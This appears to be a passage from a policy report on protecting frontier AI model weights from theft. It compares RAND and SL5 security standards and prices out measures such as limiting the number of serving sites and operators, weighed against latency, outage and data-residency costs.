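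At SL4, RAND explicitly allows several protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights. A setup may be a single device or a whole data center. Each setup must meet the standard, but RAND doesn't cap the number of setups. RAND suspects that ordinary cloud services can't meet the standard. It includes a hardware limit on the total amount of data that leaves a setup, for example 5% of the size of the weights per year.

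If that limit applies to each setup separately, as the wording suggests, 20 setups could together release the equivalent of the whole model in a year. The limit is also far too tight for a large public service. The customers in the previous section's example need 120 gigabytes of answers a day, or about 22 times the size of the model over a year. The company would need more than 400 setups to stay under the limit, and with that many, the limit would no longer protect much. RAND says the limit needs more research.

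For SL5, RAND proposed serving customers from many tamper-resistant devices that run the model but cannot output its weights. Nobody had built such a device for AI models, and RAND did not decide whether one device should be able to copy the weights to another when demand rises.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number is cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND itself thinks the number matters less if software lets people use the weights without copying them. This seems right for engineers who log in remotely, but such software does little to stop technicians who can open the machines.

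The most detailed newer guidance is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data center firms and government specialists. It requires weights to be kept inside "weight enclaves", each within a single building. A company may have several enclaves and connect offices and data centers in different places, but every building has to meet all the requirements. Any transfer too large for an enclave's outgoing data limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, so opening another enclave would mean sending the weights there by courier.

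This standard follows the weakest-link rule and sets no cap on the number of buildings, but the requirements would limit the number anyway because few buildings could meet them. They include walls that block radio signals, no windows where possible, and two specially vetted people present at all times. The draft covers training and use inside the company, and is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues expect that the most valuable use of a frontier model will increasingly be the company's own automated research. If they are right, a developer could keep its best model in one or two buildings without giving up much revenue.

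RAND's proposal for highly secure inference data centers is the closest design for serving outsiders. RAND says companies could build these centers now with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it considered SL5 not yet achievable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still uses the 2024 levels for weights. It contrasts weights, which a company can centralize on secured servers, with research ideas, which spread through conversations and documents. A model served from a dozen regions is much less centralized than that contrast suggests.

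### Comparing the measures

Suppose the ten-site fleet also has the bad site, with a 3% risk, and uses two operators that each carry a 0.5% risk. Its total risk is then 6.8%. To compare measures, the table applies them one at a time and gives the resulting risk of losing the strongest model.

| Measure | Yearly risk afterwards | Points saved | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the bad site up to the standard of the others | 4.0% | 2.8 | Building work and inspections |
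| Serve only an older model at the bad site | 3.9% | 2.9 | Worse service in that region |
| Move all sites to one operator | 6.4% | 0.5 | Dependence on one supplier |
| Keep the strongest model at three good sites with one operator | 2.8% | 4.0 | Delay, outages and lost customers |
| Halve the shared risk | 5.9% | 1.0 | Engineering work |

The reductions in risk overlap, so they can't simply be added together. Once the company has dealt with the bad site, keeping the strongest model at three sites instead of ten lowers the risk by only about 0.7 percentage points, plus any reduction from using fewer operators. But if p is 1% instead of 0.1%, going from ten sites to three lowers the risk by 6.5 points. Using fewer sites therefore limits the added risk if p is higher than estimated.

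Concentration may also lower the shared risk, q, if the company gives the strongest model its own control plane and a smaller staff. If that halves q from 2% to 1%, three good sites have a total risk of 1.3%, excluding the operator. If the model keeps the same accounts and release process as the others, q stays at 2% and soon makes up nearly all of the remaining risk.

A minimum standard works for every model a company serves, but the industry hasn't settled on one. For a July 2026 workshop, NIST (2026), the US government's standards agency, scheduled talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a framework for AI data center security. These talks suggest that people are drafting standards, but there isn't yet one that operators must meet. For now, developers have to write their own requirements into contracts and check that operators meet them.

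Cutting the number of operators reduces risk the least here, though dropping one still reduces it as much as closing five ordinary sites. But if the company drops a careful operator because a careless one is cheaper, the average risk of its sites rises, and that increase can easily outweigh the half-point reduction.

Serving an older model in a weak region reduces the loss if the weights are stolen. If the strongest model is worth $10 billion and the older one $1 billion, a 3% risk means an expected loss of about $290 million a year with the first and $30 million with the second. This works only if the older model has different weights and the region holds no key or account that could lead to the stronger one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them, so a competitor may learn something about the new model even from an old one.

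### Where companies offer their strongest models

Companies already offer different models in different places. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced that approved organizations could use the model in one region, Northern Virginia. AWS later listed Mythos 5 in the same region only, with no option to route requests elsewhere. This looks like the policy of keeping the strongest model at a few sites, at least on Amazon's cloud. But the stated reason in April was the danger that people might misuse the model's hacking skills, and the announcement did not mention weight theft.

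The restriction on Mythos 5 probably did little to protect its weights. In June, AWS launched Fable 5, which reportedly has the same weights, in Northern Virginia and Stockholm. If AWS ran Fable 5 in Stockholm rather than forwarding requests elsewhere, a thief in Sweden could have stolen Mythos 5's weights from a region that did not offer Mythos 5.

Amazon's current list has the same ambiguity. Customers in Frankfurt or Stockholm can have Opus 5.5 process their requests within Europe, but for Fable 5.1 they can only choose global routing, which may send a request to any supported region. Amazon may keep fewer copies of the more capable model, but the difference could also reflect a shortage of chips. Only the option to process requests entirely within one region shows where the weights must be. For Opus 5.5, the list gives that option in Northern Virginia, London, Melbourne and one GovCloud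 region.

No AI company is publicly known to have limited the regions where a model runs to protect its weights. Companies may have done so without announcing it, since explaining why a region is not secure enough would help attackers and embarrass the operator.

Companies can limit where they keep a model's weights without limiting who can use the model. Users in the EU and UK, for example, could in principle reach a model running in Virginia. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no publicly released model that companies delayed or withheld from those markets in the first five months of 2026. It also reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos, but those controls concerned access to the models.

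### What fewer regions cost

Distance adds a delay, which Brookings gives as a reason to serve models near their users. Sydney is almost 16,000 kilometres from Northern Virginia, and light in a glass fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip takes at least 0.16 seconds. Few people will notice that if the model takes ten seconds to answer. They might notice it in a spoken conversation, and a program that makes 1,000 requests one after another would lose nearly three minutes. Delay is therefore a good reason to have a nearby region for voice services, but a weak one for most written work.

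Avoiding outages is a better reason to open a second region, but not a tenth. If a region is unavailable 0.1% of the time, a service that depends on it alone is down for almost nine hours a year. With two independent regions, each able to carry the full load, both are down at the same time for about half a minute a year. Real regions share software and sometimes fail together, so the true figure is higher, but adding more regions that run the same software would not prevent those shared failures.

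Data-residency law is the hardest constraint to avoid. Some customers have to keep their data within one country or group of countries, so a region elsewhere can be useless to them however fast and reliable it is. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* describes regional processing through partner clouds in Europe, the United States, Canada and several Asia-Pacific countries, including India and South Korea. Processing data in a region requires a copy of some model there. It need not be the strongest model, but customers with strict legal duties, such as banks and hospitals, may be among those willing to pay most for the strongest one.

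Anthropic's *Data residency* gives the one published price for restricting location. Customers of Claude 4.6 and later models pay 10% more if they want only American machines to process their requests. This option doesn't remove weights from other countries, because other customers' requests can still go there. The price is at best a rough guide to cost, since Anthropic may charge what customers will pay.

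Still, suppose confining a model to the United States did make it 10% more expensive to serve. For a model that costs $1 billion a year to run, that would add $100 million a year. With a $10 billion loss at stake, confinement would be worth the extra cost if it lowered the yearly risk of theft by more than one percentage point. In this section's first table, giving up one region in a new country with a new operator would lower the risk by just enough.
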